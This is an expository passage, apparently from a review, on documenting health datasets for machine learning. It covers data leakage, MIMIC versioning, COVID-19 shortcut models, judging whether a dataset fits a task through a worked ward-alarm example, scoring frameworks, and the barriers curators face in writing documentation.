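The usual solution is to split the data by patient instead of by stay. Johnson, Pollard and Mark kept all of a patient's stays together when they tested their models. This requires a patient identifier, so a curator who deletes the identifiers for privacy should replace them with random ones, as the MIMIC team did. If that isn't possible, the curator can supply a ready-made split that keeps each patient on one side.

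Random identifiers can link records only within the dataset, or family of datasets, that shares them. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV both cover 2008 to 2012, so a developer who trains on one and tests on the other may use some of the same admissions for both. *Machine learning-based prediction model of acute kidney injury* used only MIMIC-IV patients treated after 2014 to avoid this. That removes the shared admissions, but someone treated in 2010 and again in 2015 could still be in both the training and test data.

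If a dataset has no identifiers, consumers can still search for duplicates. They can find identical files by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from each file. But resizing an X-ray or saving it in another format changes its hash, so consumers also need to look for nearly identical images and notes. Laitinen Imanov and colleagues suggest measuring how similar each test note is to the training notes and reporting the share of close matches at every threshold, so that developers can't pick a flattering one. This finds copied text but misses different X-rays of the same person.

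Charted times can also leak future information into a model. Nurses have traditionally recorded intensive-care observations in hourly blocks, so a value from 4:23 may have a charted time of 4:00 in MIMIC-III. A developer simulating a warning system's prediction at 4:10 might then give it a measurement that was not taken until 4:23. A second column records when staff validated the value, but it helps only if consumers know what the two columns mean.

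### Merged collections and COVID-19

In early 2020, developers rushed to build models that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Few hospitals had released images of both infected and uninfected patients, so many developers took images of the two groups from different sources.

Suppose 500 X-rays of ill patients come from one hospital and 500 of healthy patients come from another, and each hospital prints a different letter in the corner. A model that uses only the letter classifies every X-ray correctly. At a third hospital, which prints the same letter on every X-ray, the model can't distinguish ill patients from healthy ones.

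*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) showed that something like this was happening. The researchers trained models on merged collections like those other developers were using. The models were almost perfect on held-out images from the same sources, but did much worse on images from other hospitals. The researchers found that text markers and the edges of the images affected the predictions, as well as the lungs. A random test set could not reveal the problem, because it had the same link between source and disease as the training set.

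In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) reviewed 62 studies of COVID-19 models and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. One widely used set of comparison images came from children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were mostly adults, so a model could succeed by telling children from adults.

They also warn about "Frankenstein datasets", which people assemble from other datasets and release under a new name. If collection C includes collection A, a developer who combines the two gets every image in A twice, perhaps once in the training set and once in the test set. A developer might also train a model on A and test it on C, believing C is independent.

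For a rare disease, merging datasets may be the only way to get enough patients. The curator needs to keep each record's source and original identifier in the merged dataset, and to report how many ill and healthy people came from each source. A consumer can then train on some sources and test on another. If all the ill people came from one source and all the healthy people from another, no statistical adjustment can separate the effects of the disease from differences between the sources, and the consumer should look for other data.

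### Copies on other websites

A dataset can lose its documentation when it is re-uploaded, even if nobody alters the data. In *Copycats*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024) studied medical imaging datasets on Kaggle and Hugging Face and found duplicates, vague licences, missing descriptions and a lack of permanent identifiers. The originals often had better documentation elsewhere, whereas the Kaggle stroke data have no known origin.

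A copy also misses later corrections. If the original curator fixes 200 labels or withdraws a patient's images, people who download the copy still get the old files. They may not know that a newer version exists, especially if the uploader renamed the dataset.

The MIMIC team has rules for datasets derived from its data. People should share these datasets on PhysioNet under the same agreement as the original, and list the parent dataset when they submit. If they use the MIMIC name, they should add the letters "Ext", for "extracted" or "extended". The rules protect patients and let consumers trace a derived dataset back to its parent's documentation, but only when people follow them.

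Linking related datasets can also change which patients are included. Johnson and colleagues warn that joining MIMIC-IV to the X-rays in MIMIC-CXR keeps only patients covered by both, so the linked data are limited by MIMIC-CXR's emergency-department rule and narrower range of years.

### A usable change log

Consumers need to know which version they have and whether a later correction affects their results. According to the MIMIC-IV release notes, version 1.0 included no deaths outside hospital. Version 2.0 added state death records, which raised the number of intensive-care patients with a date of death from 8,223 to 23,844. A model trained to predict death within a year would therefore learn from very different labels in the two versions, even with the same code.

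Other changes corrected errors. Version 1.0 fixed a programming error that had counted some stays on ordinary wards as intensive care. Version 3.1 restored the codes for some laboratory tests, which had changed by accident in version 3.0. The notes for 3.1 list the eight tables that changed, so a consumer who used none of them can tell that the update doesn't affect their work.

Even the MIMIC release notes have gaps. The project's website still lists version 2.2 as the latest, although version 3.1 came out on PhysioNet in October 2024. Curators who publish a log in two places need to update both or replace one with a link to the other.

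For its diabetes dataset, the fictional Marle Valley Trust might keep this log:

| Version | What changed and why | Records affected | What consumers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, June 2024 | First release | 8,214 patients | Nothing |
| 1.1, October 2024 | We had converted some kidney results to new units twice; a user noticed | 2,310 results from 940 patients | Retrain models that use kidney results |
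| 1.2, March 2025 | 19 people had two records each, one from each hospital; we merged them | 38 records became 19; the total is now 8,195 | Make a new training and test split |
| Not yet fixed | Some clinics entered weight in pounds | Probably under 1% of weights | Check weights above 150 kg |

Below the table, the trust could add:

> You can report errors to the data manager at the address below or on our public error page. Reports should not include patient details. We answer within 30 days and list every confirmed error, even if we can't fix it. We provide earlier versions on request to anyone repeating a published study. Each file's hash is in the download folder, so you can check that you have the right version.

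Keeping old versions of a dataset lets researchers repeat published studies, but a curator may have to withdraw a version if it exposes a patient's identity. The log should still record that the version existed and why it was withdrawn.

Consumers should report the version they used. In April 2025, MIT-LCP (2025), the laboratory that maintains MIMIC, added a table to the processed MIMIC-IV data on Google's BigQuery service. The table records the database version, the processing code version and the exact state of that code. Researchers can copy these three values into their papers.

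Laitinen Imanov and colleagues go further and propose a machine-readable record for every step, from extraction to release, with a hash of each output. A matching hash proves that two teams have the same file, but not that the file is correct.

### Shared registers of known faults

Consumers find many of the errors that curators miss. The MIMIC team has a public code repository where users report problems, and the team's change log often gives the report's number and thanks the person by username. One user's report led to the removal of the faulty LOINC codes. But some of the numbered reports are in a private repository, so outsiders can't read the discussion behind every change.

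Curators never hear about many faults in their datasets. A researcher may describe a fault in a paper about something else, or fix it in private code, and the next team has to discover it again. Gameiro, Woite and colleagues (2025) introduced the Data Artifacts Glossary to collect such findings. It is an open, community-run GitHub repository where people can document biases and other faults in health datasets, such as the pulse oximeter's error on darker skin. MIMIC-IV served as its first example.

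Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues have started something similar for medical images. *In the Picture* (2025) describes a "living review" that links public datasets to later research on them, including new annotations and studies of shortcuts, such as the chest drains in ChestX-ray14. Its maintainers can keep updating the review, so a developer who looks up a dataset can find problems that researchers discovered years after its release.

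Both projects depend on people volunteering their findings, so a dataset may have no entries because nobody has examined it. Heavily used datasets will probably get the most attention, and small hospital datasets very little. Curators can help by linking to the registers from the download page, so that consumers know they exist.

Someone also needs to check the entries in a register. Wang and Wu's objection to the MIMIC-III weekend study was reasonable given the official documentation, but it was wrong. If it had gone into a register without a reply, consumers might have avoided a valid use of the data. A useful entry therefore names the affected version, includes code or an example that reproduces the fault, and shows whether the curator has confirmed it.

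## Judging whether a dataset fits a task

Even a confirmed fault in a dataset matters for some uses and not for others. The shifted dates in MIMIC-IV rule out a study of weekend admissions, but they don't affect a model that predicts falling blood pressure from the past hour's readings. Old data can also suit one task and not another. *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* (Schwabe, Becker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 20-year-old cholesterol results, which are a poor basis for estimating a patient's current risk of heart disease but could be very useful for finding out who went on to have a heart attack.

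Fitness therefore belongs to a dataset and a task together. Alderman and colleagues wrote separate recommendations for curators and consumers partly because people can only judge bias in relation to a defined use. A curator can describe a dataset fully without knowing whether it suits a particular tool. The consumer has to work that out, preferably before training anything:

1. State the intended use.
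2. Compare it with the dataset's purpose, population, setting, period, inputs and label.
3. List what is missing from the documentation, and ask the curator.
4. Test whatever the data allow.
5. Report what remains unknown.
6. Decide: yes, no, or only for a narrower use.

### Intensive-care records for a ward alarm

Suppose the fictional Marle Valley Trust has released records of 9,400 intensive-care stays at its larger hospital. A developer wants to use them to build an alarm for general wards, where staff sometimes notice too late that a patient is getting worse.

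"Detect deterioration early" is too vague to compare with anything. A usable statement of the intended use covers who the patients are, when the tool runs, what it predicts and what happens next:

> Every morning at six, the tool flags adults on the general wards of both hospitals who are likely to die, have a cardiac arrest or need an emergency transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. A critical-care nurse then visits them. The nurses can make about 15 visits a morning.

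The developer can now compare the two.

| | What the ward alarm needs | What the dataset has |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To find patients whose decline nobody has noticed | Records of treating patients already known to be critically ill |
| Population | All adults on the wards, most of whom recover without trouble | Only adults whom a doctor admitted to intensive care |
| Setting | One nurse for eight patients, at two hospitals | One nurse for one or two patients, at one hospital |
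| Period | From 2027 | 2016 to 2022, with a change of pulse oximeter in 2020 |
| Inputs at 6 am | Vital signs every six hours, and blood tests for some patients | Continuous monitoring, hourly urine output and frequent arterial blood tests |
| Label | Death, cardiac arrest or emergency transfer | Death, or the start of a ventilator or a drug to raise blood pressure |

The labels differ because patients already in intensive care can't be transferred to it. The curator used the start of treatment as the label instead, which depends on doctors' decisions as well as the patient's condition. The dataset also lacks patients who died on a ward without reaching intensive care, who are among those the alarm most needs to detect.

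The timing of inputs also needs checking, because a value in the file may not have been available at the time of the decision. If a nurse draws blood at 5:40 and the laboratory reports the result at 7:10, a tool that runs at 6:00 can't use the result. Coders assign billing diagnoses only after the patient goes home. A model that uses either will do better in testing than on the ward.

The developer then lists the gaps in the documentation: whether laboratory times refer to the sample or the result, whether the unit admitted patients differently when it was full, and which patients had decided against intensive treatment. The trust's data manager replies that the times are for the sample and that results usually take over an hour. Nobody knows how the admission rule changed in 2020, and the patients' decisions are in notes that the trust can't release. The developer should record the last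 two gaps as "unknown" and not assume they are harmless.

### When the outcome is rarer in practice

Suppose 50% of the patients in the intensive-care test set meet the label, compared with 2% of ward patients on a given day. The model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. Its PPV, the share of alarms that are correct, is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

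| Per 1,000 patients | Intensive care | Ward |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 500 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 450 | 18 |
| False alarms | 50 | 98 |
| PPV | 90% | 16% |

The model distinguishes the two kinds of patient equally well in both columns, but on the ward five out of six alarms are false. If the trust has 300 ward patients, its nurses would have to make about 35 visits each morning to reach five patients who are about to deteriorate. Even for half the alarms to be correct at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to rise to about 98%. The AUC would not show this problem because it doesn't depend on prevalence.

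The model's risk estimates would also be too high. To correct them, the developer converts each risk to odds, then multiplies by the odds of deterioration where the model will be used divided by the odds in the training data, here (0.02/0.98) ÷ (0.5/0.5), or about 0.02. A predicted risk of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, which become about 0.08 to 1, or a risk of 7.5%.

A dataset can therefore be suitable for training even if its prevalence differs from that of the setting where the tool will be used. Schwabe and colleagues note that developers may benefit from deliberately overrepresenting a rare condition so that the model has enough cases to learn from. But the test results should reflect the prevalence in the setting where the tool will be used.

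The correction assumes that deteriorating patients look the same in intensive care and on the ward, and that stable patients do too. That is unlikely here. A stable patient in intensive care is still very ill, so the model might raise fewer false alarms among healthier ward patients. Early deterioration on a ward may also be subtler, so the model might miss more of it. The developer can't determine the net effect by calculation alone.

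### Testing and deciding

The developer can make the intensive-care records more like ward records by deleting the arterial blood tests and keeping one set of vital signs every six hours. A test on real ward patients is more convincing. At a prevalence of 2%, finding 60 cases, enough to estimate sensitivity to within roughly ten percentage points, takes about 3,000 patient-days. Suppose the trust supplies a random sample of that size from 2022, and the results are:

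| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care records, all inputs | 90% | 90% | 16% |
| Intensive-care records, ward inputs only | 81% | 90% | 14% |
| Ward records | 65% | 88% | 10% |

The model detected 39 of the 60 cases on the wards, a sensitivity of 65% (95% confidence interval about 52% to 76%). The nurses would visit 39 patients each morning, of whom four would deteriorate, and the tool would miss two other patients who would deteriorate. The developer could raise the threshold to reduce the visits to 15, but the tool would then miss more of the patients who would deteriorate.

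The developer's conclusion might read:

> We will not use this dataset alone to build the ward alarm. It includes only patients who reached intensive care, and the model relies on measurements that wards don't take. On ward records, the model missed about a third of the patients who deteriorated, and nine in ten of its alarms were false. The dataset is suitable for comparing model designs while we wait for more ward records, and possibly for an alarm inside the same unit. We don't know how well the model works for patients who need an interpreter, because only three of the 60 cases were in that group.

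The trust has 300 ward patients a day, so a year of its ward records would contain over 2,000 cases. The developer may have started with intensive care records simply because someone had already released them.

### The 11 recommendations for consumers

The STANDING Together recommendations for consumers cover much of this procedure. The table summarizes them and adds what the developer might write if work on the alarm continued.

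| Item | What the consumer does | Ward alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Provides it for every dataset, or explains why not | The trust's documentation, plus the data manager's answers |
| Groups of interest | Names in advance the groups that the tool may serve badly | People with darker skin, because the tool uses oximeter readings; people who need an interpreter |
| Representation | Justifies the choice of data and states who is missing | No patients who stayed on a ward |
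| Use of attributes | Reports direct or indirect use of attributes such as ethnicity | Age is an input; vital signs may partly reveal ethnicity |
| Results for those groups | Compares them with each other and with the overall result | Sensitivity and its confidence interval for each group |
| Other groups | Looks for gaps that nobody expected | Results by sex, age and type of ward |
| Adjustments | Reports any attempt to change performance between groups | None; one threshold for everyone |
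| Limitations | Reports them and their implications for the tool | The label depends partly on doctors' decisions |
| Difference in purpose | Explains how the dataset's purpose differs from the tool's | Treating known critical illness, compared with finding unnoticed decline |
| Earlier assessments | Reviews existing studies of bias or impact | The trust has none |
| Risks | States the clinical risks and plans how to monitor and reduce them | Staff count missed cases every month; nurses keep their usual checks |

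Alderman and colleagues suggest identifying the groups of interest by consulting published research, clinicians, people with relevant experience and the data. They do not endorse statistical methods for equalising performance between groups, because researchers still disagree about whether these methods are valid. They recognise that companies may not want to share their data, but consider a description of the data useful even then.

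Most of the items cover differences between groups of patients, which reflects the project's origins in research on health inequity. No item specifically covers whether each input will be available when the tool runs. A developer could fill in the whole table and still train the alarm on laboratory results that arrive an hour too late, unless someone listed this as a limitation.

The recommendations also don't include a threshold for how much mismatch is acceptable. Regulators and others told the project that they found it hard to know where to set one. A general threshold would probably make little sense, since a PPV of 10% might be fine for prompting a free second look at a chart but far too low to justify an operation.

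### Scoring a dataset

A consumer with 20 candidate datasets may want a quicker method, such as the Venus score from Chicco and colleagues. It has ten questions, each worth up to one point, on the dataset's origin and purpose, privacy and licence, devices and dates, variables, patient groups, inaccuracy, noise, data preparation, publication and availability.

Two of the researchers scored 12 biomedical datasets by hand. The totals ranged from 2.7, for a Turkish dataset on mesothelioma (a cancer), to 8.1, for a collection of gene data on lung cancer, and only five exceeded 6. The averages for individual questions are more informative because they show where documentation is missing. The average was 0.85 for origin and purpose, but 0.18 for sources of inaccuracy and 0.16 for noise. Chicco and colleagues advise consumers who find such gaps either to ask the curator for the missing information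 or to look for better data.

The total score is much less useful for judging whether a dataset fits a task. MIMIC-III's score of 7.45 is the same whether a developer wants to predict deaths in intensive care, build a ward alarm or study newborn babies' hearing. Datasets with nearly equal scores can also suit unrelated tasks. A dataset of gene activity in a childhood cancer scored 5.42, and a collection of medical questions and answers from websites scored 5.43.

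Adding up points also lets a dataset's strengths offset a flaw that should rule it out. A good licence doesn't help if the dataset has the wrong label for the task. Two of the ten points are for having a journal article and being openly available, so Marle Valley's unpublished ward records could score up to two points lower on these criteria than its public intensive-care dataset, even though the ward records suit the alarm far better.

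The scores are partly a matter of opinion. The two researchers' marks had a correlation of 0.66 before they discussed their disagreements and 0.96 afterwards. MIMIC-III got full marks for availability "without restrictions", although consumers must complete a course and sign an agreement to get it. Chicco and colleagues acknowledge the subjectivity, warn that a single number may hide too much, and say that nobody should choose a dataset by its score alone. They want consumers to check separately whether the data represent their own setting.

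Schwabe and colleagues designed the METRIC framework for judging a dataset when the purpose of the AI is already known, and explicitly not for judging one "in vacuum". They reviewed 120 papers on data quality, collected 461 different terms for its aspects and condensed them into 15 dimensions. These fall into five groups: how people and devices made the measurements, how current the data are, whom they represent, how informative they are and how consistent they are.

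They classify the dimensions by how much the assessment of each depends on the intended use. Representation, currency, device error and the importance of each variable depend heavily on it. Smaller device errors are not always better, because a model trained on very clean measurements may fail on noisy ones. In the ward case, a sensor inside an artery measures blood pressure continuously in intensive care, while ward staff use a cuff on a patient who may be moving, so adding noise to the training data might improve the alarm.

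METRIC does not yet include measures, thresholds or a total score, so for each dimension a developer has to choose a measure, apply it and decide whether the result is good enough for the task. Schwabe and colleagues recommend starting with six dimensions: variety of patients and sources, amount of data, balance between outcomes, importance of variables, consistency between subsets, and human error, including wrong labels. That order is their own estimate, and they leave measuring the effects to future research. Later guides, such as *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, refer readers to the framework.

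Schwabe and colleagues write that good documentation makes assessing a dataset much easier but isn't essential. That seems too optimistic, because one of their dimensions covers the expertise of the people who made the measurements and whether anyone can trace later changes. A consumer can rarely work out either from the values alone.

METRIC is the better guide for the ward alarm because it would lead the developer to the mismatches in population and inputs. The Venus score would be quicker for ruling out datasets with too little documentation to assess.

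### Whether documentation changes what consumers do

All of this assumes that consumers read the documentation and act on it. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested part of that assumption in an experiment also published as a journal article in 2021. Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers a fictional job for a chain of jewellery shops that wanted to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour on its security cameras. All of them got a deliberately skewed sample of 171 face photographs, of which about 89% appeared to show white people and 71% showed men. Eleven engineers, chosen at random, also got a Datasheet. All 23 engineers thought aloud for about 25 minutes while planning their work, and then Boyd interviewed them.

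Seven of the 11 engineers with a Datasheet raised an ethical problem before anyone asked, compared with four of the 12 without one. This is encouraging, but the groups were small. By Fisher's exact test, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 22% of the time if the Datasheet had no effect. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when engineers may have been unusually alert to race and policing.

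Ten of the 11 engineers given the Datasheet read at least part of it without encouragement. Four first mentioned a problem while reading it, two of them in response to its disclosure that the people in the photographs might not have agreed to their publication. Engineers could see from the images that most of the faces were white, but they could not have learned about the consent problem that way. Still, 22 of the 23 engineers had named at least one problem by the end of the interview, after Boyd had asked directly about ethical issues. A manager might achieve much of the same effect by asking "What could be wrong with these data?"

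The experiment is much weaker evidence on whether engineers act on the problems they notice, because Boyd had too little material to compare the groups' decisions. Four engineers considered replacing the dataset, and all four had a Datasheet. Many of the 23 engineers worried about privacy, but only two considered doing anything about it. Noticing a problem can also lead to a bad solution. One engineer, who had no Datasheet, recognised the lack of dark-skinned faces and planned to automatically darken the photographs of light-skinned people.

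Documentation may also reassure people too easily. One engineer took the Datasheet's existence as a sign that concerns about the data had "obviously been aired", though they went on to read it critically. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* did not test documentation, but it describes similar reassurance in a clinical setting. Its participants worried little about bias because the model was trained on the same data they used themselves, which they considered representative of their patients. They may have been right, but knowing where data come from does not show how well a model works for each group.

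Other research provides little evidence about whether consumers make better choices with documentation. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* is based on interviews with 14 people at one technology company, who answered questions from the Datasheet. *Data Cards* describes its evidence, from two case studies, as qualitative and anecdotal. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) reports an experiment suggesting that a section on usage may help to promote a dataset, though a popular dataset can still be wrong for the task. Promotion is a good reason for curators to write such a section, and only about 2% of the dataset cards the paper analysed on Hugging Face had a section on considerations for using the data.

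None of these studies measured whether patients did better. Boyd's engineers didn't train a model, and their task wasn't medical. The MIMIC-III experiment on the change of record software is more relevant because it suggests that the kind of information that belongs in documentation can improve a model. But the researchers already knew about the change, so their results don't show how many developers would have read a note about it, or whether any patient would have been treated differently.

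A better experiment would ask developers to build models from a real clinical dataset with a known problem, such as laboratory results that arrive after the moment of decision. Half of the developers, chosen at random, would also get documentation that discloses the problem. The researchers could count how many in each group noticed it and how many removed the late results, then test the models on patient data from another hospital. If the true difference in noticing were as large as the one Boyd saw, the experiment would need about 40 developers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Finding out whether patients benefit would take a much larger trial in which hospitals used the models.

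## Why documentation is hard to write in medicine

Documenting a health dataset takes so much work that few curators do it. Heinke and colleagues found only 18 completed documents for health data. They already knew how much work was involved, because several of the team work on AI-READI, a diabetes dataset that the US National Institutes of Health is building for AI research under its Bridge2AI programme. Its Healthsheet took more than 15 people and over two months to finish.

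### Time and money

That figure counts people and calendar time, not hours of work. If all 15 people had worked full time, the Healthsheet would have taken two and a half person-years. It seems more likely that most of them answered a few e-mails and that it took far less work. But AI-READI should have been an easy case, because the team was collecting new data for AI and could still ask the people who had collected it.

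Documenting a dataset is harder for outsiders who come to it later. *Datasheets for Healthcare AI* (2025) describes a form with more than 50 fields. The form's developers wanted to test it on real datasets from Kaggle and Hugging Face, but they report that most lacked even basic information and that searching the related publications would have taken "exorbitant amounts of time". They filled in the form for hypothetical datasets instead.

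In *Data reuse in global health*, Waithira, Kestelyn and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people with experience of clinical research data, including researchers, policy makers and senior staff at funders and drug companies. Those who reused data said it was seldom ready for analysis, because the descriptions were incomplete and nobody had paid for enough curation. The researchers want funders who require data sharing to pay for curation too. That seems fair, because a funder who pays only for the original study will probably get a file that few people can interpret.

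Curators can recover some of the time they spend on documentation by answering fewer questions. An expert whom Rostamzadeh and colleagues interviewed reported getting about ten e-mails a day asking where to find things in a dataset. At five minutes per reply, answering them would take about 180 hours over a working year. Documentation that halved these e-mails would save more than two weeks of work a year. But a small hospital whose dataset attracts ten e-mails a year would save less than an hour.

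A common standard would also spare each team from choosing a format, but one has been hard to achieve even within Bridge2AI. Its standards group listed seven criteria for AI-ready data, including provenance and ethics, but *Standards in the Preparation of Biomedical Research Metadata* (2025) reports that each project applied them differently.

### Knowledge spread across a hospital

At the fictional Marle Valley Trust, no one could fill in a Healthsheet alone.

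| What consumers need to know | Who knows |
|---|---|
| Why 81% of C-reactive protein results are missing | The doctors who order the test |
| When the wards changed pulse oximeters | The equipment technicians |
| How staff use the four diagnosis codes for foot ulcers | The billing coders |
| How the kidney results got their new units | The engineer who wrote the conversion |
| Which uses the ethics committee approved | The research office |

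The Healthsheet interviews show a similar division. Machine learning researchers were the main ones to bring up dataset contents and versions, while clinicians mostly brought up device calibration, inclusion criteria and data collection sites. Documentation written by only one of these groups would probably leave out much of what the other knows.

In a survey reported in *Biomedical Data Manifest* (Bottomly, Suciu and colleagues, 2026), most of the 20 people who answered a question about responsibility for documentation said that several people on their team shared it. This could mean that everyone contributes what they know, or that everyone expects someone else to do the work. The researchers suspect that many teams have no dedicated data staff, and propose that teams agree on who contributes to each stage and what skills they bring. A curator could start by putting a name or job title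 beside each answer in the documentation, so that colleagues also know whom to ask when something changes.

### Records whose makers have left

Some of the people who could answer questions about older medical datasets have retired. One Healthsheet participant needed to follow patients for 10 to 20 years, and so had to use datasets that could be 30 years old. Newer datasets can't replace these because they don't yet cover enough years. The participant said that detailed documentation from when the data were collected would have made the work much easier.

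People can forget the history of a measure they still use every day. Rostamzadeh's team cites the EDSS, the most common scale for disability in multiple sclerosis. Its developers defined it using men the US Army hospitalized with the disease during the Second World War. A consumer looking at EDSS scores for women in their thirties is unlikely to guess this.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues tried to document three datasets that other people had made and found that much of the information had been lost. They searched official websites, code repositories, papers and news articles, and often needed several sources to answer one question. How staff or devices had acquired each value was among the hardest things to find out. They could not determine this for some fields even in MIMIC-III, one of the better documented of the three.

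The team easily found who had funded MIMIC-III and MSOAC, a collection of multiple sclerosis trials. For Floodlight, a collection of phone tests, they could only assume from the website that the drug company Roche had paid. Only MIMIC-III came with summary statistics. The team often couldn't tell who had curated the data, and concluded that only a dataset's creators could explain why they had made it.

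The team also struggled to find versioning terms that suited both a dataset released once and one that grows continuously, as Floodlight does. They thought it unreasonable to expect the original curators to document every popular variant of MIMIC-III, and hoped that users of those variants would do it.

The case studies overstate the difficulty of documenting one's own dataset, because a curator would have found many of these answers more easily. They better reflect the difficulty of documenting a dataset once its curators are no longer available.

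Documentation can still be worthwhile when it is written after a dataset is already in use. Rostamzadeh's team cites the Datasheet that Bandy and Vincent wrote for BookCorpus, a collection of books that companies had used to train language models. Bandy and Vincent found several thousand duplicated books and a heavy skew towards some genres, all of which they could detect from the files themselves. A hospital's files would not show, for example, why a clinic stopped weighing patients in 1994. The easiest way to recover that kind of information is to interview long-serving staff before they leave.

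### Privacy rules

Documentation can accidentally reveal identifying details that the curator removed from the dataset. ASPE's *Approaches to Developing Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets and Areas for Future Research* (2026), a report for the US health department, describes two accepted ways to de-identify American records. Under one, "Safe Harbor", the curator removes 18 kinds of identifier, including places smaller than a state and dates directly related to a patient.

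Suppose Marle Valley's curator wants to explain an extreme potassium result and writes, "This value is real. The patient collapsed at the village fair in June 2019." Consumers will know not to delete the value, but anyone who was at the fair may recognize the patient. The curator could instead write, "We checked all potassium results above 8 against the original records," which gives consumers a reason to keep the value without helping anyone identify the patient.

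The second method, "Expert Determination", lets curators keep more detail if a qualified expert finds that the risk of re-identification is very small. But it requires its own rigorous documentation and validation, which curators must complete before they can share the extra detail with consumers.

Gubser, Schulte-Althoff and colleagues, in *Stances toward data governance*, studied four German projects that set out to share data for AI in nursing care. They point out that such projects may have to persuade data protection officers, ethics committees and other decision makers at several hospitals. The people who approve a release risk being held liable now, while the benefits may take years and go to someone else. The researchers classified the projects' approaches to this problem as progressive, integrative or protective.

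The study covers data sharing rather than documentation, but an official who is nervous about a dataset will probably be nervous about its documentation too, and deleting a doubtful sentence is easier than assessing it. Curators could reduce the number of these decisions by agreeing in advance on standard wording for common subjects, such as equipment changes.

### Commercial secrecy

Companies that sell health data have another reason to disclose little, because their methods of combining and cleaning records are part of what they sell. Alberto and colleagues explain that American companies can sell de-identified records without patients' consent or public disclosure.

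Many commercial databases come from insurance claims. The basic versions often lack smoking status, race and deaths, which buyers must pay extra to get. Many also cover mostly working-age people insured through an employer, and large employers supply data more often than small ones.

These differences can affect medical findings. Alberto's team describes a study of a group of diabetes drugs and the risk of sudden cardiac arrest, which found inconsistent results in public Medicaid claims and a commercial database called Optum. Medicaid covers people with low incomes or disabilities, among others, while the Optum data covered people with commercial insurance, and the two recorded different information. Researchers who could afford only one database would not have known that the other led to a different result.

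Secrecy about data can also make a finished product harder to judge. The software company Epic built a model to predict sepsis, using data from 405,000 patient encounters at three hospital systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model, but an outside test found that it predicted sepsis poorly. Alberto's team attributes its popularity to how easily it fitted into the Epic record software the hospitals already had. A hospital that knew the dates and the number of sites would have had a good reason to test the model on its own patients first.

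According to an ASPE report, most medical AI models are trained on proprietary data. But public datasets aren't always documented. The report lists 27 public datasets for training AI on health records, nine of them synthetic. Only 10 had documentation of the creation process, and only seven had documentation of the annotation process.

Alberto's team favours open databases such as MIMIC, which has supported more than 4,000 studies. Companies can take part too, as Philips did when it worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on an open database covering 208 American hospitals. Where a vendor won't release its data, buyers could at least insist on a description in the contract. Stating the dates, the population and the missing columns would reveal little about how the vendor cleans its data.

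### Fear of criticism and lack of credit

Curators may also worry that an honest description will put people off. One of the Healthsheet participants imagined having made a "very weird" dataset and wanting to "hide that a bit or bury it". Waithira and colleagues heard about contributors who feared exploitation or damage to their reputations. They report that this mistrust leaves valuable data unused, while researchers keep returning to a few familiar datasets. Gubser and colleagues cite earlier research in which data providers feared misinterpretation, legal liability and losing an advantage over competitors.

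When disclosure is voluntary, curators can reasonably fear that admitting errors will lead developers to choose other data. Suppose two hospitals both have errors in 5% of their recorded weights, and only one discloses this. A developer may choose the other hospital's data because it seems cleaner. If both hospitals had to disclose the errors they knew about, the honest one would be at less of a disadvantage. The other could still lie, but that is riskier than saying nothing.

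Many of the Healthsheet participants also said that curators get little credit for documentation. One complained that "publications are valued more than data sharing" and suggested that promotion committees count the datasets a researcher has shared. Another thought that getting curators to document their data would take "either a carrot or stick", such as organisations refusing data that aren't in a standard format. The participant who had imagined a weird dataset thought standardised reporting and regulation could eventually make documentation compulsory.

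Others worried more about the effort than about being required to write documentation. One thought it fair to ask for a datasheet from someone who had worked hard on releasing a dataset, as long as writing it wasn't the most time-consuming part of the project. Another pointed out that people who release open-source software spend a lot of time on documentation simply because this is accepted good practice.

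These are the opinions of 21 people, some of them recruited through other participants, who were talking to the team that designed the form. They explain why curators might not document their datasets, but don't show which incentive would work. Heinke and colleagues know of no career or funding rewards for documentation and want clear guidelines from funders, journals and data repositories. Bottomly and colleagues suggest giving each document a permanent identifier, so that curators can list it in grant reports as they would a publication. That would be easy, but it will help only if the people who read grant reports value documentation.

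### A shorter form for biomedical data

Bottomly's team also tried to reduce the work of documentation. They reviewed four existing formats, including the Datasheet, the Healthsheet and the Data Card, and merged their fields into a list of 136. They then removed overlaps and fields that belonged in a model's description, which left 100.

They then asked staff in a cancer research network of five American academic medical centres to rate 83 of the fields, leaving out the other 17, which covered general information. An "essential" rating was worth five points, "less essential" three and "non-essential" zero. The team counted a field as relevant to a group if its average score was at least 4. Twenty-seven people took part, and the team excluded four who had answered too few questions.

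The remaining 23 fell into two groups of roughly equal size. Clinical and laboratory scientists considered 33 fields relevant, while data managers and computational researchers considered 48 relevant, with 27 fields in common. Only the clinical group favoured fields on suitable and unsuitable uses. The computational group favoured fields on the kinds of future update and on how closely the people who made the labels agreed, both of which the clinical group scored below 3.

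Many of the fields confused people. Both groups gave the maximum score to the time of the last and next updates, but a quarter of the computational group found the question unclear. Only 12 fields were relevant to both groups and clear to at least 95% of each.

The resulting form, the Biomedical Data Manifest, contains the 17 general fields and the 54 fields relevant to at least one group. Curators can skip sections that don't apply, and readers can filter the finished page to suit their role. The accompanying software can fill in part of the form for datasets in two public repositories.

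The form has 71 fields, fewer than the merged list but still a lot. For comparison, Heinke and colleagues counted 67 distinct items in the entire Healthsheet, although the two teams divided up the questions differently. The filter mainly saves time for readers, since someone still has to supply the answers.

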